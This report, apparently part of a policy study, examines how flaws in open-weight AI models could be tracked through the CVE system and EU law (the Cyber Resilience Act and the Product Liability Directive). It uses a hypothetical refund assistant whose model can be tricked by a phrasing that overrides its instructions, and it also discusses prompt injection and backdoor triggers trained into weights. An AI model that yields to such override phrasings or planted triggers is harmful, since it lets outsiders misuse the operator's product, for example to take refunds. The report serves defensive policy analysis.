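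The October update was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them left over from the earlier fix. Another flaw, described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026), reopened the same line of attack days later. Anyone who had updated in October and stopped following the news was at risk again.

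### What the refund company would need to know

The company with the refund assistant is in a worse position than the hospital with the invoicing program, because a hobbyist and a compressor have both changed its model. When the original developer discovers a phrasing that makes the model ignore its instructions, the company needs to learn:

- that its file descends from the developer's model, and from which version
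- that the developer has published a warning about that version
- whether the flaw survived the fine-tuning and compression
- what a customer could do with the flaw in this particular product
- what to do until someone publishes a corrected version of the compressed model

A scanner can often recognise Log4j inside a larger program because the library's files are identical to the published ones. But fine-tuning and compression change a model's weights, so the model's hash no longer matches the original. The company therefore has to rely on whoever compressed the model and the hobbyist to have each recorded which model they started from.

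Knowing which model the assistant was built from would still not show whether it is vulnerable. A program that includes Log4j 2.14.1 contains the faulty code, even if attackers cannot always reach it, but a fine-tuned model may have lost the original's flaw, kept it or become easier to trick. The only way to find out is to test it with the phrasing that tricks the original model. The developer would have to share that phrasing, or a test built from it, with people it does not know, and publishing it would also give it to attackers. PHP's developers could limit early details to a few large hosts that covered much of the web, but a model developer may not know which companies run copies of its model.

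The company does know that its assistant can issue refunds. Once it hears of the flaw, it can require an employee to approve each refund while it tests the model, without waiting for the developer, the hobbyist or whoever compressed the model.

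## CVE records and flaws in model weights

The company with the refund assistant can protect itself once it learns that its model has a flaw. With ordinary software, companies usually learn of flaws through a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a unique number for one known vulnerability. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. The CVE Program began in 1999, when security tools had no common names for flaws and comparing their results took a lot of work. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs the Program.

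Until 2016, MITRE produced CVE records itself. It now shares the work with numbering authorities, which include software companies, open-source projects and security researchers. The CVE Program (2024) counted 412 of these authorities in October 2024.

### From a report to a fix

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in Loader, an imaginary program that loads models from files and runs them. Versions 2.0 to 2.6 do not check the length of one field in the file, so a specially crafted file can make the computer run an attacker's code. The researcher reports the bug privately to the maintainers.

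The maintainers are a numbering authority, so they get the first chance to assign a number. They have to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten.

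The Loader bug qualifies easily. The maintainers reserve a CVE number, write a fix and release version 2.7 with an advisory. They then have 72 hours to publish the CVE record. The record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, describe the flaw and its type, and link to a public page about it. The Loader record lists versions 2.0 to 2.6 as affected and 2.7 as fixed.

The maintainers or a government analyst also score the flaw, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether a victim has to act first, and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed value, and a formula combines the values into a score. Under version 3.1, the Loader bug would score 7.8, because the victim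 has to open a file. It would score 9.8 if an attacker could do the same damage over a network without the victim's help.

Each user's security scanner then compares the components on that user's systems with the products and versions in the records. If the refund company runs Loader 2.3, its scanner reports a match and an employee installs version 2.7. This works even if Loader's maintainers don't know that the company uses Loader.

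The scanner can find a match only if the record and the company's inventory identify Loader the same way. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on standard software identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). When a record lacks one, a person has to work out whether it applies.

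Fixing the code itself is getting easier. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he was discussing needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them.

### When the maintainer is absent or disagrees

If the flaw is already public and Loader's maintainers refuse to assign a CVE number, or do not answer the researcher's report within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of numbering authorities. If the Root agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another authority assign the number. This may be an authority of last resort, such as MITRE. If the flaw is not yet public and the maintainers deny that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use a dispute procedure.

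A supplier cannot block a CVE record by declining to write one. According to the notes of the CVE Program's 2024 workshop, somebody else will write it, and the supplier can then dispute it. The disputed record stays public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. For disputes that never end, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that some people wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others thought it more useful to show readers both sides.

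Software that nobody supports can also have a CVE record. If none of the affected products still receives fixes, the numbering authority adds an "unsupported when assigned" tag. Under the CVE Program's *End of Life EOL Assignment Process*, a vendor gets the first chance to assign numbers to flaws in its old products. It cannot prevent a number from being assigned, and the Program does not expect it to investigate or repair the flaws. The tag would fit the hobbyist's model in the refund example, because the hobbyist no longer maintains it.

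The growing number of flaws found with AI has made this harder. Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program's July forum that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign the CVE number. Authorities of last resort also rely on suppliers to confirm technical details, and overloaded suppliers may not do so in time.

### Funding and the backlog

CISA is the CVE Program's only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In April 2025, its contract with MITRE nearly ended but was saved at the last minute. This showed how much companies worldwide rely on one agency's budget for the names of software flaws. Some experts have since asked whether another organisation should take over.

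By late 2026 the Program was still running under CISA. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill. Officials later warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the Program to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

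Numbering authorities published 48,171 CVE records in 2025 and more than 67,000 in 2026 by mid-September. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, gives a forecast of 96,000 for the year, about twice the 2025 total. In September CISA published a plan to improve the records' quality. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told Starks that the plan was more a basis for a framework than a finished framework, and that many of its proposed measures of success could already be calculated, but that nobody was publishing them.

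NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where it adds to CVE records the severity scores, weakness types and product identifiers that many scanners depend on. In 2024 NIST fell far behind, and unanalysed records piled up. The CVE Program responded by urging numbering authorities to add scores and weakness types themselves. Edwards (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* that submissions to the NVD more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, and that in August 2026 NIST was asking the public how to modernise the database.

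Any plan to add flaws in AI models to the CVE system has to take into account that the people who would check the new reports already have more work than they can handle.

### A malicious file in a model repository

The CVE system handles the Loader bug well because Loader is ordinary software, but a malicious model file is different. A file uploaded to a hosting platform might look like a useful model but run harmful code on any computer that loads it. This is possible with pickle, an older Python format for saving data, because a pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers.

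The CVE Program's rules forbid numbering authorities from treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A malicious file does what its author intended, so there will be no corrected version. An authority may assign a CVE number if someone has tampered with a legitimate product, for example by replacing a popular model's official files with a malicious copy.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that any CVE record should describe the loading software that ran the harmful code, since converting the model to a safer format removes the risk. This is reasonable when the code is packaged with the weights. Conversion would not remove a harmful behaviour trained into the weights, however, because the weights would keep the same values.

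The most useful response to the malicious file is for the platform to delete it and warn everyone who downloaded it. Exact copies are easy to identify because they have the same hash. Security companies also keep lists of malicious packages, but they do not all use the same names. According to the documentation page *Risks in AI models*, one of them, Mend, gives these packages its own identifiers, which usually have no connection to a CVE record.

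### A harmful behaviour in the weights

The phrasing that makes the refund company's model ignore its instructions is harder to record. The weakness does not depend on Loader or the file format, and a derivative model can inherit it.

A CVE record usually gives a range of versions of one product, such as Loader 2.0 to 2.6, and the developer's own releases would fit this pattern. Package URLs, a common format for identifying software components, can already identify the exact upload of a model on Hugging Face. But the hobbyist's copy and the compressed copy are separate products with their own names and version numbers, and a popular model may have thousands of other derivatives.

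The rules require a single number when several products share the vulnerable code, and recommend separate numbers when the authority is unsure whether they do. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so it is unclear whether a derivative shares the original's flaw in this sense. An unsure authority that followed the recommendation could assign a separate number to each derivative. It could also add the derivatives to the original's record with the status "unknown", but somebody would have to find them all.

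It is also not obvious which product is at fault. NVIDIA compares a model to a database. When an attacker steals data by typing database commands into a website's search box, the website is at fault for passing them to the database. By the same reasoning, the refund company is at fault for giving customers access to a model that can issue refunds.

The comparison is useful but imperfect. A website's programmers can stop this attack completely because databases can accept text strictly as data. Language models have no equally reliable method, since they process the company's instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of text. The company can therefore limit the damage from a trick but can't make the model immune to it.

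Under the CVE Program's rules, if a component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. If there is no secure way to use it, the component's flaw gets a single number. The refund company could use its model safely by having an employee approve each refund, which suggests that the company's product should get its own number. But other companies with the same model would not see a warning about their own products, even though the same phrasing might work on them.

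Confirming the flaw takes more work too. A tester can confirm the Loader bug with a single file, but language models usually choose words partly at random, so a phrasing may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If it works 5% of the time, a tester has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing it work in 20 attempts, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The success rate can also change with the company's instructions, the randomness setting and the compression. A useful record would give the test conditions and the success rate, but CVE records have no standard field for the rate.

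Finally, numbering authorities normally count flaws as separate vulnerabilities if they can be fixed independently. One length check fixes the Loader bug, so it counts as one vulnerability. Training a model to resist one phrasing may not stop slightly different wording, but it may also block other phrasings that nobody had reported. It is therefore hard to say whether 50 working phrasings are one flaw or 50.

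The CVE rules recommend assigning a number whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of an easy repair would not by itself rule out a record.

### The CVE Program's position on AI

The CVE Program has not excluded AI models. Its rules forbid numbering authorities from deciding whether to assign a CVE number solely because a product uses AI. In October 2024, its AI working group roughly agreed that a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy might get a number, but a poor response from a language model would not. The group also noted that companies offering language models generally don't specify what their models will not generate, according to the Program's workshop notes.

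This makes the wording of a model card important. Suppose the card for the refund company's original model states that a customer's message cannot override the operator's instructions. A phrasing that does override them then breaks an explicit promise, and a numbering authority can judge it against that promise. A card that warns only that the model may make mistakes gives the authority a much weaker basis for judgment. A developer who wants to avoid CVE records therefore has a reason to keep its card vague.

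An authority might refuse to assign a number even when there is a clear promise. The rules recommend against assigning one merely because someone can get around an "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting or limiting attacks. An authority could put a model's safety training in that category, since developers do not claim that it always works.

The Program has found it difficult to settle on more detailed guidance. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey by its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The following month the Program published a post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*. By October the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations releasing AI products. The playbook covers prompt injection, in which an outsider uses text to trick a model into following their instructions, and bugs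 in the software that loads models. The group told the Program's board that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

MITRE also maintains a catalogue of the types of weakness that lead to vulnerabilities. The catalogue now has an entry for software that fails to neutralise untrusted text before putting it into a model's prompt. However, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* acknowledges that it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses that allow them.

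OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, has a stricter policy that excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour. People can report these through separate safety channels. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves. Excluding model behaviour makes sense for ChatGPT, which OpenAI can update itself. It is less satisfactory for gpt-oss, because users have to replace their own copies, as they would with flawed software, and reports sent to OpenAI through a safety channel don't reach them.

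### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI models

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a reporting system designed for AI. They came from software security, machine learning, law and policy, among other fields, and argued that AI was far behind software security in handling reports from outsiders. They used "flaw" more broadly than the CVE Program uses "vulnerability", so it includes safety problems that would not count as security failures. They made three proposals:

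- Researchers would use a standard report form, with details such as the affected versions, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates, and would follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- New shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it might concern, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

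Of these, the shared infrastructure is what the refund company needs most. A standard form would help the developer understand the report, and legal protection would make a researcher more willing to send it, but neither would get the warning to the company.

Other researchers had already suggested using the model card to define what counts as a flaw. The card would state what the model is for and how well it should perform. A reporter would then have to show that the model falls short, using enough tests to rule out chance. This approach suits behaviour that varies between attempts, but it depends on the developer writing a card specific enough to test.

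Several organisations have since built or proposed parts of a system. OpenAI's policy came out eight months after Longpre and colleagues' paper. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* reports that the US government's AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about threats to AI and encouraged companies to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing cybersecurity channels. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch responsible for the CVE Program, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should have a larger role in the program.

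The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws that their systems discover. During the six-month pilot, participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and propose a fix where feasible. If the supplier of the flawed product is not a numbering authority, the AI company can assign a number after 72 hours, unless someone else already has. The pilot should help handle the large number of software flaws that AI is uncovering, but it is not designed to record harmful behaviour in the companies' own models.

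None of these measures would get a report about one model's behaviour to everyone running its derivatives. For open weights, that is the most important part of Longpre and colleagues' proposal.

### Are there too many flaws to number?

Critics of assigning CVE numbers to behavioural flaws argue that the list would be endless and mostly useless. People constantly find new jailbreaks, and the same attack may work on dozens of models. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* objects that CVE records already create much noise and that AI systems do not behave the same way every time, so adding models would make things worse. NVIDIA argues that attackers can manipulate any model they have unrestricted access to. If so, a CVE number would only record something true of all models, without helping anyone fix a particular one. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models and would have to deal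 with records about them, but its argument does not depend on this.

The critics are right that a CVE record stating only that a model "can be jailbroken" would be worthless, because everyone who uses the model should assume so. A report that a particular kind of phrasing overrides the instructions of a named release in 30% of 200 attempts is much more useful. Other people can check it, and a company can test its own copy and temporarily restrict what its product does.

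As a possible exception, NVIDIA accepts that a CVE record may be worthwhile when an attacker trains a hidden trigger into a model, because the altered weights are a specific thing people can track and the behaviour is reproducible. But an accidental flaw can also be reproducible and specific to one set of weights. The refund company would lose the same amount of money whether an attacker had planted the phrasing or ordinary training had left the model open to it.

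The number of reports is a more serious problem. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the CVE Program's July forum that the CVE system exists to name flaws, that a growing catalogue does not mean people have lost control, and that only a small fraction of records need urgent action. Even so, somebody has to check each report before it gets a number. The Program's rules recommend numbering flaws that could cause significant harm or that require someone other than the supplier to act. That would not exclude many flaws in open weights, because users have to act on almost every flaw in a model they have downloaded.

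A workable scheme would probably need a stricter threshold, such as a minimum success rate together with a serious consequence, and would group similar phrasings under one number. It would work better as a list separate from CVE, with fields for test conditions and parent models, and a link to a CVE record when the same problem causes an ordinary security failure. The CVE Program's overloaded staff would then not have to judge model behaviour, but the separate list would need funding for its own reviewers.

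### Who would hear about the refund flaw

Suppose a researcher finds the phrasing in the original model and reports it to the developer. If the developer has a policy like OpenAI's, the report goes to its safety team and gets no CVE number. The developer may train a better model and amend its model card, but no scanner will notify anyone.

Suppose the developer's model card had promised that customers could not override the operator's instructions, and the developer agrees to assign a CVE number. The record names release 1.0 of the original model. A company could then get a match if it runs that release, lists it in its inventory and uses a scanner that recognises models. The refund company's inventory, if it includes the model at all, lists the compressed file under the compressor's name.

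| Party | Bug in Loader 2.0 to 2.6 | Phrasing, with a CVE record for the original model | Phrasing, reported only to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Scanner match, if it uses Loader | Told by the researcher | Told by the researcher |
| Hobbyist | Scanner match, if the hobbyist uses one | Only by following news of the original model | Only if the developer publishes a warning and the hobbyist reads it |
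| Compressor | Scanner match, if the compressor uses one | Probably not, since the compressor's card names only the hobbyist's model | Probably not |
| Platform | Scanner match, if it runs Loader | Could find the record, but the CVE rules do not require anyone to tell it | Only if the developer tells it |
| Company | Scanner match | No match | No warning |

The refund company could therefore learn within a day of a bug in the program that loads its model, but never learn of a flaw in the model itself.

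A bill of materials listing the model's ancestors would partly close this gap, because the company's scanner could then report that the assistant descends from an affected model. The company would still have to test its own copy. If the phrasing works on that copy only 5% of the time, an employee who tries it 20 times could easily never see it work and conclude that the assistant is safe.

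## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and Product Liability Directive

Two EU laws, both adopted by the European Parliament and Council in 2024, give companies that sell software a reason to find out what it contains. The *Cyber Resilience Act* sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The *Directive on liability for defective products*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, determines who pays when a defective product harms someone. Lawmakers wrote both after the Heartbleed and Log4Shell vulnerabilities exposed how many products depend on free components. Both laws place most of the burden on the business that sells the finished product, and little or none on people who give software away. It is less clear how they apply to model weights, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for model developers.

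### Contributors, stewards and manufacturers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. Under Article 3(22), it applies only when someone supplies the product in the course of a commercial activity, although the product may be free.

People who contribute code to an open-source project they do not control have no duties under the Act, according to recital 18. A volunteer who publishes a project and earns nothing from it has none either. Recital 15 mentions donations above cost and profitable support services as possible signs of commercial activity. The Commission's guidance of July 2026, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), is more generous. Under the guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit even if the donations exceed the costs, and the option to buy support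 separately does not put free software on the market. The guidance is not binding, but it should reassure the maintainers of a project like OpenSSL, which depends on support contracts.

The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Many software foundations qualify, but an individual cannot be a steward. Article 24 requires a steward to write a cybersecurity policy that covers how its developers document and repair vulnerabilities. The steward must also cooperate with the authorities and, if it is involved in developing the product, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It does not have to write technical documentation for the software, and authorities cannot fine it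 for any breach of the Act.

A manufacturer is anyone who makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. Its main duties are to:

- assess the product's security risks and keep the assessment up to date (Article 13(2) and (3))
- exercise due diligence over components from other people, including free ones (Article 13(5))
- report any flaw it finds in a component to whoever maintains the component, and share its fix if it has written one (Article 13(6))
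- handle vulnerabilities in the whole product for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter (Article 13(8))
- give users security instructions and a point of contact that is not just an automated tool (Article 13(17) and (18))
- write technical documentation before the product goes on sale and update it during the support period (Article 31)

Under Recital 34, due diligence might involve checking a component's history of security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running extra tests. Riskier components require more work. Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials, which the authorities can request. The Act does not require them to give it to customers, so the hospital in the Log4j example could not count on receiving it.

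Many companies sell one edition of their software and give away another. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an assessment for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, points out that the Act's English and French versions differ on whether such a company can be a steward. The English text requires a steward to be "other than *a* manufacturer", which apparently excludes any company that manufactures anything. The French text requires only that it be "other than *the* manufacturer", so a company could sell one product and be the steward of another. Both versions have equal legal force. The Commission's guidance goes further than either and lets a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free edition of the same program. Fermigier welcomes this but notes that it depends on guidance the Commission can revise.

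### Reporting since September 2026

The duty to report began on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, in November 2025, but its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* of July 2026 still gave both dates.

Article 14 requires a manufacturer to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. As ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, it must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to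 a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users and explain how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer takes too long, the response team can tell users instead.

Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that ENISA's reporting platform was running by mid-September. Fermigier found that, at launch, manufacturers had to type their reports by hand into about twenty fields and could not attach files. There is little public evidence yet of whether the reports have helped anyone. ENISA's first analysis of them is due by September 2028.

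The PHP flaws were an early test of the reporting duty, because attackers started trying to exploit them about five weeks after it began. On Fermigier's reading, a company selling a product that contains PHP would have to report an exploited flaw only if the product included the vulnerable code and an attacker could reach it. The company would therefore have to know its components well enough to check this within a day or so.

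Manufacturers are also still waiting for some of the technical standards that will help them comply. The first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Liability for defective software

The Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Some countries will miss that deadline. Five days before it, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

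The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to Recital 13, reproduced by Lexaris, software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. The developer or producer of software, including the provider of an AI system, counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can also be liable for a missing security update while it still controls the software, as Januschewsky explains.

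Article 2(2) of the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data rather than money can also count as commercial.

Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds free software of this kind into a commercial product can be held liable for defects in that software. The volunteer who wrote it is not liable, because they never put a product on the market. For example, if a company sells a heating controller that contains a volunteer's free timing library, and a bug in the library causes a fire, the injured homeowner can claim from the company. The company probably cannot recover the money from the volunteer, whose licence disclaims liability. An "as is" clause does not protect the company from the homeowner's claim,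 because Article 15 forbids contract terms that exclude liability to an injured person.

The directive does not require a model card or any other safety document, but it makes records more valuable. Under Article 9, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when a product is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, and a company with no test results would struggle to rebut that presumption.

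The directive covers only some kinds of harm. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In a podcast introduced in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

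### Whether model weights count as software

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of "computer code". A weights file consists of numbers, which a separate program loads and uses. The law firm BCLP reads the definition broadly in *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, counting every piece of code that enables someone to give instructions to a computer. Weights might not meet even this definition, since the loading program contains the instructions and the weights only determine the results. But the program does almost nothing useful without the weights, and changing them can change everything the product does. A court interested in the law's purpose could reasonably treat the two as one piece of software.

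Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act coordinates its requirements with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which presupposes that some AI systems are products under the Cyber Resilience Act. Garberding (2026), in slides for a university seminar, treats AI systems as covered by both laws and asks how a bill of materials could list weights, training data and fine-tuning. But an AI system includes the program that runs the model, so this does not settle whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers someone who publishes only the weights. According to Orrick, the Commission may later issue guidance on the overlap with the AI Act.

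The answer matters more to the developer than to a company selling a finished assistant, because the assistant is software under any interpretation. That company has to assess the risks of the whole product, wherever they come from.

If weights are software, the developer's duties depend partly on whether they are open-source software. The Act's definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute the software. If Schneier is right that training data is a model's source code, most open-weight models do not meet the source-code requirement. A licence that forbids certain uses may also disqualify a model. A company that released such a model free of charge could then be a full manufacturer, because the relief for unmonetised open-source software would not apply. A laboratory that also published its training data and code would have a better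 claim to that relief. The definition would reward openness, though lawmakers probably did not write it with AI laboratories in mind.

Free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. For example, a laboratory might give away a model's weights and charge for access to the same model on its own servers. One could argue that the free release is commercial because it advertises the paid service. The laboratory could reply that people who download the weights never have to buy anything from it.

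There is similar uncertainty about whether weights are a product under the Product Liability Directive. Recital 13 excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, and a lawyer could argue that a file of numbers belongs in that category. A company that builds the weights into a product could not rely on this argument, because the directive's definition of a component includes any intangible item.

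Even if both laws apply to model weights, they cover only part of what a model card contains. A prompt that lets customers steal refunds probably counts as a vulnerability under Article 3(40) of the Cyber Resilience Act, which includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broader than the one some CVE numbering authorities use in practice. But because the Act is about cybersecurity, it does not require anyone to record how often a model invents facts, treats groups of people unequally or gives useful advice about biological weapons, unless this also creates a security risk.

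### The refund chain under both laws

The hobbyist and the compressor have no duties under either law if they publish their versions free and earn nothing from them. Fine-tuning may well be a "substantial modification" under the Cyber Resilience Act, but Article 22 makes the modifier responsible as a manufacturer only if they supply the result commercially. If the compressor started charging for its files, it could become a manufacturer and have to document at least the part it changed.

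The developer's duties under the Act depend on whether weights count as software and whether the developer makes money from them. A university that released the model with its data and code would have no manufacturer's duties, but might be a steward if it kept supporting the model for commercial users. A company that sold the weights would be a manufacturer if weights are software. Under recital 20, the platform is outside the Act if it only hosts files, but it could count as a distributor if it supplied the model commercially.

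The refund company may also be outside the Act. The guidance covers software that users obtain and run on their own side, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* contrasts an app that people install on their phones with software they access remotely. If the company runs the assistant on its own servers and customers reach it through a website, there is no product for the Act to cover. But if the company offers a shopping app that needs the assistant for one of its functions, the assistant counts as "remote data processing" and the company has to secure it as part of the app.

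If the company instead sells the assistant to other shops, which install it on their own computers, it becomes a manufacturer. Suppose an employee discovers that thieves have been using the phrasing to obtain refunds from one of these shops. The company then has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours from the discovery to send a fuller notification. It must also tell the affected shops and suggest how they can protect themselves. From December 2027, Article 13(6) will require the company to report a flaw in the model to whoever maintains the model, which the model's Apache licence does not require.

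The report would probably go to whoever compressed the model, who may not read it and has no legal duty to pass it on. Article 23 requires companies to tell the authorities, on request, which businesses supplied their products, but this does not help if the supplier was an anonymous volunteer. Other makers of assistants might still learn of the flaw from the European vulnerability database. ENISA adds publicly known flaws reported through the reporting platform once a fix or other protection is available, if the manufacturer agrees. But the entry would describe the company's assistant, so another company would have to realise that its own product used a related model.

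The Product Liability Directive applies to the website version of the assistant, since it covers software used over the internet. But the thieves have cost the company money without injuring anyone, so the company has no claim against the developer under the directive. The directive would matter more if the assistant's answer described an outdoor heater as safe to use in a bedroom, and the fumes poisoned the customer who had asked. The customer could argue that the company had supplied defective software. The company might reply that bad advice is only information, which the directive excludes. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answers count as information, and it would be strange to give the maker of a program that generates dangerous advice the same protection as the publisher of an e-book.

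### Should the seller have the duty?

There is a good case for making the business that sells a product responsible for its documentation. It can use revenue from the product to pay for testing. It can contact its customers, and they know whom to complain to. In the refund example, only the company knows that the model can issue refunds, and only the company can limit them. A volunteer with the same legal duties might stop publishing.

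The seller also chooses the components. If it has to write a risk assessment, a detailed model card and a developer's record of correcting problems quickly save it work. Developers who want companies to use their models have a reason to offer both. The law can therefore influence developers who are in other countries or charge nothing, without regulating them directly.

The main objection is that a product maker cannot document what only the original developer knows. The maker can test whether the refund phrasing works, but it cannot tell from the weights which hazardous texts the developer filtered out of the training data. Few shops that want a customer-service assistant could repeat the attack tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and hundreds of companies repeating them separately would be wasteful.

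Product makers already have this problem with ordinary software. Doc McConnell of Finite State, quoted in The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026), said that many companies lack accurate software inventories and have limited insight into the third-party components in their products. Finite State has a commercial interest in these companies' compliance problems, but the Log4j response is consistent with his claim. A company with enough time and skill can at least read OpenSSL's source code, but it cannot usefully read model weights.

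Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's due diligence depends on the risk, and the guidance does not make manufacturers responsible for whether each free component complies with the Act by itself. This is fair to manufacturers, but it may mean that nobody has to write the missing document. The Act gives manufacturers no right to demand test results from a volunteer and does not require a steward to publish any.

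Article 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others assess the security of an open-source component. Twenty companies that use the same model could split the cost of one assessment, if the law treats the model as open-source software. According to Fermigier, the Commission had not created such a programme by September 2026, and the question of who will pay open-source maintainers is unresolved. Article 13(6) requires manufacturers to send maintainers reports and fixes, but does not require manufacturers to pay them.

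The objection is convincing against giving the seller the whole duty, but much weaker against requiring the seller to document the product's permissions, the seller's own tests and the model's origin. A seller that cannot find out enough about a model can choose another, provided that a better-documented one does the job equally well. The refund company could have downloaded the developer's own release, which had a card describing that exact version, though running it would have taken almost four times as much memory.

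## What developers publish when they release weights

Nearly all popular open models now come with a model card, so the company with the refund assistant would probably have found something to read if it had compared models before choosing one. How much it learned would have depended on the model. Z.AI's card for GLM-5.3 is mostly benchmark scores, while the technical report on the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 is more than 130 pages long.

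### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, took the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and checked what came with each:

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
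| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy lists the uses of a model that its developer forbids. Chae and colleagues counted 21.2% of the models in their sample as having one. They did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would have almost doubled the share, to about 40%. The stricter count is more useful, since someone could download a Qwen model, read everything that came with it and never learn that the policy existed.

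The researchers also searched the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories from a NIST guide to generative AI. They counted a model in a category if its card contained even one matching word. Information security had the most models, with 288, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

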